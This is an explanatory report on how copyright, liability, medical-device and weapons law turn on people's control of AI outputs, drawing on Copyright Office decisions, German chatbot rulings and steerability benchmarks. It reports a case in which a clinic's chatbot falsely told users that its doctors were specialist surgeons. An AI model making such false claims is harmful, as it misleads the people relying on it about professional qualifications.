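# Legal rules that depend on how well people can control AI outputs

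## What does it mean for a legal rule to depend on control?

Many legal rules give a person a right or a duty because that person controlled what happened. Artificial intelligence (AI) complicates these rules because people can start an AI system without choosing, or being able to foresee, exactly what it will produce. The problem arises in copyright, liability for harm, the approval of medical devices and the law of war. In all four fields, the dispute is about the system's output, which may be a text, an image, a diagnosis, a decision or an action.

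Under U.S. copyright law, whether an artist owns an output can depend on how much the artist controlled it. The comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* has pictures that its author made with Midjourney, a service that generates images from prompts, which are instructions in ordinary language. In February 2023 the U.S. Copyright Office, which registers copyrights, accepted the author's text and the arrangement of words and pictures but excluded the pictures themselves. The Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) explains more generally that, with the technology then generally available, a prompt alone does not give the user enough control over a work's expressive elements, meaning its particular form rather than the idea behind it.

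Aesthetify, a German firm that sells Botox and laser treatments, put a chatbot on its website. When a user asked whether the firm's two directors, "Dr Rick" and "Dr Nick", were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot answered yes. Both men are doctors, but neither has a specialist qualification. Nobody at the company wrote the answer, and the claim had never appeared elsewhere on its website. Aesthetify argued that the system ran largely on its own, but in May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated the answer as the company's own conduct. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the court did so because the company was responsible for the tool and could exert sufficient influence over it. The judgment was not final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), and the company may appeal to the Federal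 Court of Justice.

The artist had too little control to own the pictures, while the company had enough to be held responsible for the chatbot. The two decisions are consistent because they concern different kinds of control, held by different people.

### From prompt to output

A generative model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, often billions of them, which the developer's software adjusts during training until the function reproduces patterns in a huge stock of examples. A typical text model then works through an output one fragment of a word at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment. The software draws one fragment according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the fragments, the probability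 of a whole output is

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Many image models instead start from a field of random noise and remove it in steps, with the prompt guiding each step. In both designs, the prompt makes some outputs more likely than others, and the user receives one sampled from them.

A prompt is also short compared with the output it has to control. The U.S. Copyright Office demonstrated this by giving Google's Gemini a prompt of about 340 characters describing a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. A square image 1,024 pixels on each side holds more than three million colour values. That comparison exaggerates the freedom, since most combinations of colours are visual static, but the prompt still left a great deal open, including the cat's breed, size and pose. The model's weights and the random draw determined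 those details, and they also put the newspaper in a human hand. The image lacked the finely detailed wood that the prompt did mention. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

Some products also rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the image model. ChatGPT, for instance, automatically wrote longer and more detailed prompts for DALL·E 3. The cat example is a single case from January 2025, and it doesn't show how well people can steer newer models. Answering that requires experiments on steerability, which is how well a user can get a model to produce an output that meets their goal.

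### Five senses of control

People who speak of controlling a machine may mean any of five things:

- Specification: the output has the features the user asked for. A customer orders a cake with "Anna" on it in blue icing, and that is the cake the baker hands over.
- Repeatability: the same input gives the same output again. One button on a vending machine drops the same chocolate bar every time.
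- Predictability: someone can say in advance what range of outputs or effects will follow. Nobody can call the roll of a die, but everybody knows that it will not be a seven.
- Intervention: a person can correct, override or stop the system in time. A driving instructor has a second brake pedal.
- Comprehension: a person can check the basis of an output before relying on it. A diner can add up an itemised bill before paying.

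A system can offer one of these without the others. The clearest example is the random seed, the number from which a computer usually calculates its "random" draws. Fixing the seed fixes the draws. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that Midjourney users who repeat a prompt with the same seed, say 123, receive nearly identical images, although even such systems cannot always guarantee perfect consistency. A fixed seed therefore provides repeatability without specification. It would bring the cat back with the same stray human hand each time, and it would not add the missing wood.

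The gap between what a prompt described and what the picture contained is much better evidence that users lack control than the variety of outputs from identical prompts, which the Office treats as a further sign. Setting a seed can remove nearly all of that variety without giving the user any more control over what the picture contains. The Office comes close to this view elsewhere, when it writes that the degree of a person's control matters, not whether the result can be predicted.

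The other senses of control can also occur without one another. A request for a limerick about a dog may produce a different limerick about a dog every time, so the user has specification without repeatability. Aesthetify had intervention without comprehension. It switched its chatbot off after the complaint and later brought it back with a filter, though nobody could trace what caused the false answer. A person may also understand a machine well and still be unable to stop it. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes a technician on Earth who steers a Mars vehicle by radio, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole.

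Some apparent disagreements about control are about what the word means. Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, write that users of ordinary generative tools keep almost complete control over the system's actions by revising prompts and choosing among results. The Copyright Office compares the same activity to re-rolling dice. Mukherjee and Chang are describing a form of predictability, in that an image generator will always generate an image, whatever it looks like, while the Office is asking whether the user specifies what the image looks like.

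### User, deployer and developer

It also matters whose control is at issue. The user types the prompt and picks among the outputs. The deployer, the business that offers the system to users, chooses the standing instructions that accompany every prompt, the documents the system draws on and the filters an output must pass. It can also switch the system off. The developer builds the model and shapes how it behaves for everyone by choosing the training data and methods. The user therefore has the most control over the features of a single output. Deployers and developers have more control over the range of possible outputs, but they usually don't know what the next prompt will be.

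One company can be both deployer and developer. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. The statements linked a publishing house to subscription scams. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that the court held Google liable because it had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the court also found Google could have checked the summary against its sources. So the court relied on Google's comprehension, or something close to it, as well as its control, even though Google had argued that users could follow the links and check for themselves.

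Agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, make the division harder to draw. Mukherjee and Chang imagine two researchers who ask the same agent to analyse climate policy. One might receive a report based on econometrics and the other a report on political feasibility, because the agent came across different journals. Each researcher's next request then responds to what the agent has written. After enough rounds, they argue, nobody can tell which elements came from the person and which from the machine, and the law may have to treat the two contributions alike. This is a serious problem for authorship, which depends on who originated the work. It is less serious for liability, because even then it is usually clear who could have limited the agent's tools or shut it down.

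### Why courts and lawmakers look to control

In copyright law, control shows who authored a work. In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), the defendant argued that a photograph was the product of a machine and had no author. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the photographer was the author because he had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and draperies, and drawn out the expression he wanted.

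Control also matters to blame, since it seems unjust to blame people for what they could not have prevented. A third use of control, which has little to do with that kind of justice, is to decide who should bear the cost of an accident. If the law places the cost on whoever can reduce the danger most cheaply, that party has a reason to do so. In war, attackers need control to comply with the law. They must direct their attacks at military targets and weigh the civilian harm they expect, and a commander who has no idea what a weapon will strike can do neither.

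These purposes require different amounts of foresight. A court deciding whether to blame someone for a particular result will normally ask whether that person could have foreseen it. A rule can assign a risk to someone who could have made such results less likely, even if that person could not have foreseen the particular one.

### The responsibility gap

Whether people may be held responsible for what they could not foresee is an old question, and writers on AI now discuss it in the form Matthias gave it. Matthias starts from the premise that responsibility requires control, meaning that a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose among alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which lists what the machine will do. Common knowledge can serve as the manual. Someone who burns down a house with a candle in normal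 use is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

A machine that keeps learning after it is sold upsets this arrangement, because no manual can list behaviour the machine has not yet learned. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so the executive misses an important meeting. The maker might be able to prove that waiting times will approach an optimum in the long run, but neither the maker nor the operator could have predicted this wait. Nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible, and Matthias calls such cases the responsibility gap. Human supervision will not always close this gap. For example, a machine built to diagnose lung cancer where there is no pathologist will not have one to check its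 diagnoses.

Today's chatbots fit this account imperfectly. A model's weights usually stay fixed while customers use it, so its maker can at least test the same model the public will use. The uncertainty comes more from the random sampling of outputs, the variety of prompts and the difficulty of interpreting the weights. Matthias anticipated this last difficulty, observing that people can learn what a neural network contains only by testing its behaviour.

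The main reply to Matthias concerns the decision to use the system rather than the single output. A company may be unable to foresee a particular false answer, but it can foresee that some answers will be false, and it can decide whether to run the chatbot, on which subjects and with what checks. Matthias allows in a footnote that a maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning of their dangers, but sets this aside as "a different point", though for many legal purposes it is the one that matters. Matthias deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together. The reply depends on separating them, because a court can order a company to stop, or to pay, without finding that it deserves blame. The Hamm court took much the same approach, accepting that no human decision lay behind the individual answers but holding that the company's influence over the chatbot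 as a whole was enough.

The court's evidence for that influence is open to question, however. It pointed to the instruction and keyword filter that Aesthetify later used to suppress the false claim. This shows that the company could deal with a fault once it knew of it, but not that it could have found the fault beforehand. Härting observes that deployers are likely to learn of an infringement only from the faulty output itself. Whether a deployer could have found the fault earlier hardly matters for an order to stop, but it matters much more for criminal guilt. Part of the gap in responsibility remains there, because a deployer may take every reasonable precaution and still cause a grave harm that nobody foresaw. Insurance or taxation can then spread the cost, as Matthias notes they do for other blameless accidents, but they don't hold anyone responsible for the harm.

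The four fields differ in the sense of control they rely on and in whose control it is.

| Field | Control that matters most | If it is present | If it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Specification of the expressive elements, by the user | The user is the author of those elements | In the United States, the generated elements have no copyright |
| Liability for harm | Predictability and intervention, by the deployer or developer | That party is likely to answer for the harm | Fault is hard to establish, and the victim may bear the loss unless liability without fault applies |
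| Medical devices | Predictability of performance, by the maker; comprehension and intervention, by the clinician | The regulator has grounds to approve the device | The maker may have to supply more evidence or narrow the device's use |
| Autonomous weapons | Predictability of effects and intervention, by the commander and operators | The commander can judge beforehand whether an attack would be lawful | The commander cannot make that judgement, and the attack may be unlawful |

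## How well can people steer AI systems, and how is that measured?

An AI-generated image may fall short of what the user wanted because the model can't produce that image, or because the user can't find a prompt that produces it. The U.S. Copyright Office's cat example doesn't show which of these happened. Since 2025, researchers have built tests that measure the two causes separately. Most of the tests use images and short texts, because testers can easily compare these with what the user wanted.

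### The producibility gap and the steerability gap

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, write a user's shortfall as a sum. Let X be the set of all possible images and S the set that a particular model can produce. The user's goal is a function r, which gives every image a score for how well it would serve that user. Write r\*(X) for the best score any image could earn, r\*(S) for the best score among the images the model can produce, and r(h) for the score of the image h that the user ends up with. Then

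r\*(X) − r(h) = [r\*(X) − r\*(S)] + [r\*(S) − r(h)]

The first bracket is the producibility gap, which comes from the limits of the model. The second is the steerability gap, which comes from the user's failure to get the best image the model can produce. Suppose someone wants a poster of a city's tram lines. The ideal poster scores 10, the best one the model could draw scores 8, and the one the user gets scores 3. The producibility gap is 2 and the steerability gap is 5, so a model that could draw better posters would address only the smaller gap. The gaps can also move in opposite directions. A model that could draw only one picture would have no steerability gap, but it would be almost useless because its producibility gap would be large for most requests.

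Normally nobody can calculate either gap, because the goal is in the user's head and nobody can search through every image a model might make. Vafa and colleagues avoid this problem by giving people a goal. They prompt a model with a caption, show the resulting image to a participant without the caption, and ask the participant to reproduce it with the same model in five attempts. The producibility gap is zero because the model has already made that image. Any difference between the participant's images and the original is therefore the steerability gap, and other people judge its size.

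The experiment covered ten image models, including DALL·E 3 and several versions of Stable Diffusion, with 277 participants and 554 goal images. Judges found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory and were very satisfied with 10%. Refining the prompt didn't reliably help. The fifth image was closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Individual models ranged from 51% to 74%.

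Some of that improvement may be luck, since anyone who tries five prompts gets five chances at a good result. To measure this, Vafa and colleagues had a language model write variations of the participants' first prompts without seeing the goal or any of the images, then compared its best attempts with the participants' best. The model achieved 52% of the participants' improvement with the same number of attempts, and 87% with twenty. This suggests that people do steer by looking at their results and adjusting, but that random rewording would produce about half of their apparent progress.

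It is less clear whether the problem lay in the prompts or the models. Judges compared each prompt with two images, the goal and the one the prompt had produced, and decided which it described better. They chose the goal 54% of the time for first prompts and 62% for fifth prompts. Vafa and colleagues treat this as a failure of the models to match what people write. But the figure for first prompts could also mean that users left out the details that would distinguish the two images. The rise to 62% is better evidence against the models, because it suggests that people's descriptions of the goal improved more than the images did.

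### Random seeds, sampling and the choice of interface

Letting people choose the random seed as well as the prompt made no significant difference to how close they came. Vafa and colleagues tested this on the eight models that allowed it, because every attempt in the main experiment had used a new seed, which could have made the models harder to steer. Choosing a seed is little help to someone who doesn't know how it will change the output.

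People steered one version of Stable Diffusion better when the researchers restricted it to a single seed, so that the goal image and the attempts used the same one. The restriction also narrowed the range of images the model could make, so the steerability gap shrank but the producibility gap grew. Users can't always fix the seed, however. *Mi-Ripple* (2026), which tested repeated editing through two commercial channels for OpenAI's image models, reports that neither gave access to seeds or sampling settings. Whether users can reproduce an output can therefore depend on which settings the provider exposes.

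A different interface made much more difference than the seed. In a second experiment, with 500 participants, people wrote only one prompt. In each round the software then showed them two variations of the current image, and they either picked one or kept what they had. The researchers had trained the software, using simulated users, to judge how different the two variations should be. From the first image to the last, similarity rose on average more than twice as much as it did for people who rewrote their prompts. The gain was 0.053 against 0.025 on ordinary pictures, and 0.072 against 0.029 on abstract tile patterns, which are hard to put into words.

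That experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a small and early model, and the ten models in the main study all date from 2024 or before, so the 60% figure may not hold for current products. The task was also unusually strict, because most people who want a picture of a lighthouse would accept many different ones. Newer models also accept pictures as input, so a participant today might just upload the goal image, and the test would need new rules.

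The finding about interfaces has held up better. *VIF-Bench* (Oshima, Yoshimura and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models with up to seven reference pictures at once, plus boxes showing where things should go and arrows showing the direction of light or wind. For models that could interpret such marks, drawing a constraint often worked better than describing it. When the instruction was in words, a moderately detailed description worked better than an exhaustive one, so a longer prompt does not always give more control. However, the models that followed the marks best were also more likely to leave boxes and arrows in the finished picture.

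Vafa and colleagues also ran a smaller test on five language models. Participants saw a headline and a rewritten version of it, and tried to get the model to produce the rewritten version. Judges were very satisfied with fewer than one in five results, and participants' last attempts beat their first only about half the time. But participants could not type words from the target headline. Someone who knows the exact words they want can put them in the prompt, so the result applies mainly to people who would recognise a good headline but could not write it themselves.

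### Mapping the range of a model's outputs

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), researchers at Apple and two universities, apply control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering physical systems such as aircraft. They start with a property that software can measure, such as the length of a text, its formality on a scale from 0 to 1, or the number of objects in an image. The reachable set from a given opening to a conversation is every value of that property that some series of user inputs can produce within a certain number of turns. A model is controllable over a set of values if users can reach all of them from every opening. If users can get a chatbot to write a three-word reply after a friendly greeting but not after a long complaint, three words is reachable from the greeting, but the chatbot isn't controllable at that length.

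A tester can't try every input, so the method draws inputs at random and records where the outputs land. To see how many trials this takes, divide the property into N bins. If a bin comes up with probability p on each trial, the chance that it stays empty through m trials is (1 − p)ᵐ. With N bins, the chance of missing any that are at least this likely is no more than N(1 − p)ᵐ. The tester wants that chance to be no larger than some small number δ. Solving for m, and requiring at least as many trials as there are bins, gives

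m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

With ten bins of formality and both δ and p set to 0.05, log(0.005) is about −5.298 and log(0.95) is about −0.0513. Their ratio is 103.3, so the tester needs 104 samples to be 95% confident of having seen every level of formality that comes up at least 5% of the time.

This result assumes nothing about how the model works, so an outsider can apply it to a system whose weights are secret. But an output that appears in 4% of conversations may never show up in the sample, and 4% is a very high rate for a dangerous output. To be equally confident of catching anything that happens once in 10,000 conversations, the tester would need about 53,000 samples.

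The cost also rises steeply when the claim has to hold across different openings. A second bound in *GenCtrl* gives the number of openings to sample:

k ≥ log(εδ′) / log(1 − α)

Here α is the share of openings allowed to fail, ε limits the error from values wrongly counted as controllable, and δ′ is the risk of having sampled too few openings. If α is 0.1 and ε and δ′ are both 0.05, the tester needs 57 openings. The risks of error in 57 separate estimates add up, so each estimate has to be stricter than the one above. With a δ of 0.001, each estimate takes 180 samples, and the full test takes 10,260 conversations for an overall confidence of just under 90%.

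Cheng and colleagues also measure how closely the outputs follow the requests, because a model may be able to reach a value without doing so when asked. For example, a chatbot that chose its formality at random would eventually fill all ten bins, but its users would have no control over how formal it was. The models did worst on this measure.

One study asked three small open language models to write stories at a requested level of formality. After each try, the user told the model its score and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Without examples, none of the models became fully controllable within five turns. With five examples in the first prompt, two of the three did, but they often overshot the target even though the feedback told them exactly how far off they were. Larger models did better, but one with 14 billion weights still missed the requested formality by about 0.25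 on average in a single turn, compared with 0.33 for random answers.

Results varied widely from task to task. One of the same language models was almost perfect at producing an odd or even number on request. When image models were asked to draw a specific number of objects, from zero to twenty, on a white background, the best had a typical error of about three and a half objects. Image models were worse at putting an object in a requested corner, and Cheng and colleagues found that users couldn't control colour saturation. Making language models always choose the most probable next fragment, instead of drawing one at random, didn't make them easier to steer or change the broad pattern of their results.

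These guarantees hold only for the prompts, openings and measuring software that the tester chose. A certificate that people can control a chatbot's formality would not cover the length of its replies, and might no longer hold if people phrased their requests differently.

### Missing the target and changing something else

A user can fail to get what they want in a way that a single score hides. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked language models to rewrite texts, and placed each text at a point in a space with four dimensions: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary, and length. The original text is at z₀, the user wants to move it to z\*, and the model delivers a text at ẑ. The steering error is the distance between z\* and ẑ. Chang and colleagues split it into two parts:

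- miscalibration = the error along the line from z₀ to z\*, divided by the length of that line
- side effects = the error at right angles to that line, divided by the distance from z₀ to ẑ

Suppose a text scores 0.3 for both difficulty and formality. A user asks a model to raise difficulty to 0.7 and leave formality unchanged, and the model returns a text that scores 0.6 for both. Difficulty is 0.1 short of the requested rise of 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Formality rose by 0.3 when it should have stayed the same, and the text moved a straight-line distance of about 0.42 across the two dimensions, so side effects are 0.3/0.42, or about 0.71.

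The models behaved much like that example. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, had the best median score for side effects in the study, at 0.718. Larger models were generally better at changing the requested quality by the right amount, but hardly better at leaving a text's other qualities unchanged. When the researchers asked for a text to be made harder to read without mentioning formality, it usually became more formal too. The median steering error was 0.535 for requests that went against this tendency, such as harder but less formal, and 0.404 for requests that went along with it.

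More explicit instructions, without the usual warning to change nothing else, cut the median miscalibration of a smaller Llama model from 0.667 to 0.444 but did little to reduce its side effects, which remained severe. The model could produce good answers but rarely did, so generating several and keeping the one closest to the target worked better. With four tries, it beat every larger model that had one. Further tries brought small gains, with each doubling reducing the median error by at most 0.031.

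Retraining helped most. In a simpler version of the test with only difficulty and formality, Chang and colleagues trained the small model to reduce its steering error, which fell from an average of 0.300 to 0.119. Average side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160, but the untrained model's average was low partly because it had returned 13% of the texts unchanged, and unchanged texts have no side effects. The trained model didn't do this. Only someone with access to the model's weights could retrain it this way.

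All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers measured the results with simple formulas, which can count syllables and parts of speech but can't measure whether a rewritten paragraph still has the tone its author wanted. The researchers also described the size of each change to the models only as "slightly" or "much", so some miscalibration was inevitable.

### What the best models could do in 2026

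Image models have become much better at following instructions. GenEval, a 2023 benchmark, checks whether pictures contain the right objects in the right colours, numbers and positions. The top score has risen from 0.61 at its release to about 0.90. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, argue that such tests have become too easy to show where the best models fail, and they wrote 801 prompts that are meant to be as hard as possible. Examples include a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun, and 23 dice that add up to 131. To score a picture, software finds the relevant objects, draws boxes or lines on the picture and checks each condition. Its results matched those of human annotators on 95% of questions.

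The strict score is the percentage of tasks in which the image meets every condition. Google's Nano Banana Pro scored highest among image models, at 23.9%, followed by Seedream 5.0 Pro at 15.1% and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 at 14.9%. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model that drew by writing web page code, scored 40.5%. Code lets a model place exactly 23 dice and add them up, but the pictures are less attractive, with GPT-6 Astra getting 4.61 out of ten for looks and GPT-Image-2.5 getting 5.51.

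Hu and colleagues chose the prompts for their difficulty, so 23.9% isn't the chance that an ordinary request succeeds. They also left out tasks in which the software couldn't locate the objects it needed to check, which happened more often with weaker models. The trend across releases is clearer, with OpenAI's image models rising from 5.2% for GPT-Image-1 to 14.9% for GPT-Image-2.5.

A failure on one of these prompts could reflect either of the gaps that Vafa and colleagues describe. One experiment helps to distinguish them. Hu and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite each prompt before it went to GPT-Image-2.5, and the strict score rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. The image model was the same, so it must already have been capable of many of those pictures, and at least some of the original failures came from a steerability gap rather than a lack of ability.

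The biggest gains came on tasks with a hidden calculation, where the score rose from 6.5% to 55.8%. If a user asks for 23 dice totalling 131, for example, a rewriter can work out in advance which numbers the dice should show. The user gets what they asked for, but software chose the numbers. The user may also have had no influence over the colour of the table or the direction of the light, even if the strict score is perfect.

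### Editing one thing without changing the rest

Serious users of these tools tend to generate a picture and then ask for one change after another. This should give them more control, as long as each change leaves the rest of the picture alone. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MTEdit*, tested whether it does by making eight successive edits to each of 100 images. After every edit, an AI judge compared the result with the original image and all the instructions so far, and scored out of ten how well everything else had stayed the same.

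| Model | Rest of image preserved, edit 1 | Edit 8 | Instruction followed, edit 1 | Edit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 9.79 | 7.51 | 9.75 | 8.83 |
| GPT Image 2 | 8.72 | 5.81 | 9.02 | 7.11 |

Part of the decline comes from a scoring rule that sets both scores for an image to zero from the first edit that fails badly on either measure. But preservation fell further than obedience, meaning the models kept doing most of what users asked while gradually losing what users had asked them to keep. The rule can't explain that difference, because it lowers both scores together.

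Many AI image editors regenerate the whole image for each edit, so parts that should stay the same can change. *Agent Banana* (2026) describes how these parts drift, turn by turn, towards the textures and styles that the model tends to produce, even when each result looks realistic. Short tests can miss this drift. *ACEdit* (2026) points out that several published benchmarks chain only three to five edits, too few for the drift to build up.

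*ConserveEdit* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested how much Qwen-Image-Edit, an open model, changes parts of an image that it was not asked to change. The test used 1,053 requests for which people had marked the area to edit. After one edit at low resolution, the colour values outside that area had typically moved by about a quarter of their full range, though this measure also counts a slight shift or zoom as a change. The drift was much smaller at the resolution the model was designed for.

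The remedy is to paste only the marked area back into the original, which keeps every other pixel identical. This works well when a person draws the outline, but when software drew it, 48% of turns still altered a nearby face or piece of lettering that should have been protected. Jiang and colleagues then added separate checks on the protected parts and rejected any edit that failed them. This reduced such alterations to 2% of turns, but only 53% of turns ended with a successful edit that stayed within the limits.

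*Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 58 editing systems on 1,000 tasks that require some thought, such as showing how a scene will look later. Recent models preserved appearances well, and most of their failures came from not working out what the edit should be, rather than from drift. The best, a version of GPT-Image-2.5, got 56.6% of the tasks right. A user of a leading model can expect the rest of the picture to survive one or two changes fairly well, but can rely on this much less over eight or ten.

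### Which senses of control the tests measure

Nearly all of this work measures specification, but the standards differ. Vafa and colleagues test whether a user can get a whole image. Hu and colleagues check for a list of features and ignore the rest of the picture. Chang and colleagues, like the researchers who study repeated editing, also check whether what should have stayed the same did. A person could do well by Hu and colleagues' standard and badly by the other two, so a claim that users "can control" a model means little without a stated standard.

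*GenCtrl* is the only one of these tests that measures predictability. Its reachable sets show the range of outputs that a given range of inputs will produce, at least for outputs that aren't rare. It also compares requests with results, which is another measure of specification.

In the main experiments, researchers make outputs repeatable by fixing a seed or always choosing the most probable token. They do this to study something else rather than measure repeatability itself. The editing tests involve a mild form of intervention, since each new instruction can correct the last result. But the user has no time limit, and the worst outcome is a spoiled picture. None of the tests measures whether a person could stop or override a system before it did harm.

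None of them measures comprehension either. The judges could see whether an image matched its goal, but nobody had to work out why a model had produced it or whether the model had a sound basis for it.

Only Vafa and colleagues had real people steer models toward a goal, and those models are now out of date. The later benchmarks use prompts that researchers or software prepared in advance, so they measure how well current models respond to instructions, but not how well ordinary users give them.

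## When does prompting make someone an author in the United States?

The U.S. Copyright Office says that prompting a current image generator does not by itself make someone an author, however many prompts they write. No American court has yet decided whether the Office is right, though courts in some other countries have ruled on similar claims. *Allen v. Perlmutter* raises the question more directly than any other American case. It concerns a man who entered at least 624 prompts to make one picture and wants to register copyright in the whole picture.

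Copyright in the United States begins as soon as someone creates a work, without any paperwork. But owners generally have to apply to the Copyright Office for registration before they can sue a copier, and a certificate leads courts to presume that the copyright is valid. If the Office refuses, the applicant can still sue, but without that presumption. The Office's view of prompting therefore matters to artists, even though courts don't have to share it.

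### A work with no human author

Stephen Thaler, who builds AI systems, applied in 2018 to register the copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named a program, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author and wrote that it had created the picture autonomously. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that an author must be human. The court pointed out that many provisions of the Copyright Act make no sense if the author is a machine. For example, copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, according to the Artificial Inventor Project, which backs Thaler's position.

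Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine. The court did not consider this argument because he had given it up before the Office. It put aside disputes over how much AI may contribute to a person's work, calling them "neither here nor there". *Thaler v. Perlmutter* therefore establishes that a work needs a human author, but not how much that human has to do. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) observes that neither the courts nor the Office has drawn a bright line. The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it.

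### From idea to expression

In its January 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office considered how much a person has to do to be an author, after receiving more than 10,000 comments on AI and copyright. Its argument begins with the long-standing rule that copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. Anyone may paint an opera in space, as long as they don't copy another painter's version. The author is normally the person who turns the idea into a fixed expression.

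The U.S. Copyright Office has stated that prompts work as "instructions that convey unprotectible ideas" (quoted in Barry Sookman's *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI*, 2025). A detailed prompt may contain the expressive elements a user wants, but it doesn't control how the system turns them into a picture.

The Copyright Office illustrates the limits of prompting with a test that generated a picture of a pipe-smoking cat. The system left out the detailed wood that the prompt requested, and it added a facial expression and clothes under the cat's robe that the prompt didn't specify, as the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report* notes. The Office concludes from such gaps, and from the different pictures that identical prompts produce, that users do not control how their ideas are expressed.

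The same reasoning applies when the user revises the prompt, because each revision only requests another interpretation from the system. When the user stops, they have accepted one of those interpretations, which the Office argues is not the same as creating it. The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence* compares this to claiming copyright in a work one has found.

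Courts have decided similar disputes between people. In *S.O.S. v. Payday*, a woman told programmers what tasks her company's software should perform and how it should sort data, but the court held that she was not an author of the program. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes*, a builder supplied a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings, and he was not their author either. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce*, by contrast, Andrien had assembled a set of maps and directed a printer in detail how to combine them, so he could be the author of the result even though the printer made it.

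The U.S. Copyright Office's main brief against Allen, *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), cites all three cases. In these cases, authorship depends less on who did the physical work than on how much expression the person following the instructions had to add. For example, someone is the author of a letter they dictate, but not of a polite complaint they ask an assistant to write.

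The Office limited its conclusion about prompts to "current generally available technology". It promised to monitor developments and consider whether to revise its conclusions, but it did not specify how much more control users would need. The cat picture shows why that is hard to specify. The model left out the wood that the prompt asked for, and newer models follow prompts better. But the prompt didn't specify the clothes under the robe, so even a model that followed it perfectly would have had to make them up. If leaving such details to the model is enough to defeat a claim of authorship, better prompt-following won't help users who write short prompts unless they decide more of the picture themselves.

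### At least 624 prompts

Jason Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney in 2022, and it won first place in the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair. In *Plaintiff’s Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial* (2024), Allen describes starting with a mental image of women in Victorian dresses and space helmets, performing opera on a stage in front of a large round window. Midjourney returned four pictures after each prompt. Allen studied them to see which instructions had worked, then rewrote the prompt and tried again. He estimates that generating and reviewing alone took about 114 hours.

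Allen also used Midjourney's "variations" feature, which makes four more pictures like one the user has chosen. Once he had a picture he found acceptable, he enlarged it, corrected details in Photoshop, and enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI.

Allen applied to register the picture in September 2022, naming himself as the only author and not mentioning AI. The Office learned about Midjourney from press coverage of the prize and asked for the prompts. Allen refused to disclose any of them, including the last one, but listed the subjects they covered, such as the type of scene, the tone, the colours, the composition and the era. One of his reasons was that showing the prompts "could have the effect of explaining a magic trick". A better reason was that the Office had set no standard for the prompts to meet and would probably have treated them as ideas anyway.

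The Office's examiner found that Allen had added creative authorship of his own to Midjourney's image, and offered to consider registering that part of the work if he excluded the generated material from his claim. Excluding it takes only a brief statement, which the Office also requires from a publisher who adds an introduction and illustrations to a novel that is no longer in copyright.

Allen declined to limit the registration to his retouching, and his complaint suggests why. Such a registration would have been of little use against people copying the underlying image. A man in Australia had put the whole picture into his own work and argued that this wasn't theft, because Allen had never owned it. Someone else was selling reproductions on Etsy. The Office refused the application in December 2022 and confirmed its refusal twice, the second time in September 2023. Allen sued a year later.

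### Midjourney's manual and the owl pitchers

The U.S. Copyright Office did not have Allen's prompts, so it had to argue from how Midjourney works in general. Its brief relies heavily on the company's manual, in which Midjourney advises users to focus on the main concepts and avoid long lists. Midjourney also warns that anything they leave out "will be randomized", and that a request for a party with no cake will probably produce a cake.

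The brief adds examples from the manual and from the Office's file on *Zarya of the Dawn*. One prompt described a happy white bunny with low ears. Of the four bunnies Midjourney drew, several had high ears, one was missing an ear and at least one looked unhappy. A longer prompt described a hologram of an elderly woman inside a Star Trek spaceship, but the woman in the result wasn't elderly and the setting was generic science fiction. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green owl pitchers that differed in shape, shade of green and eye colour.

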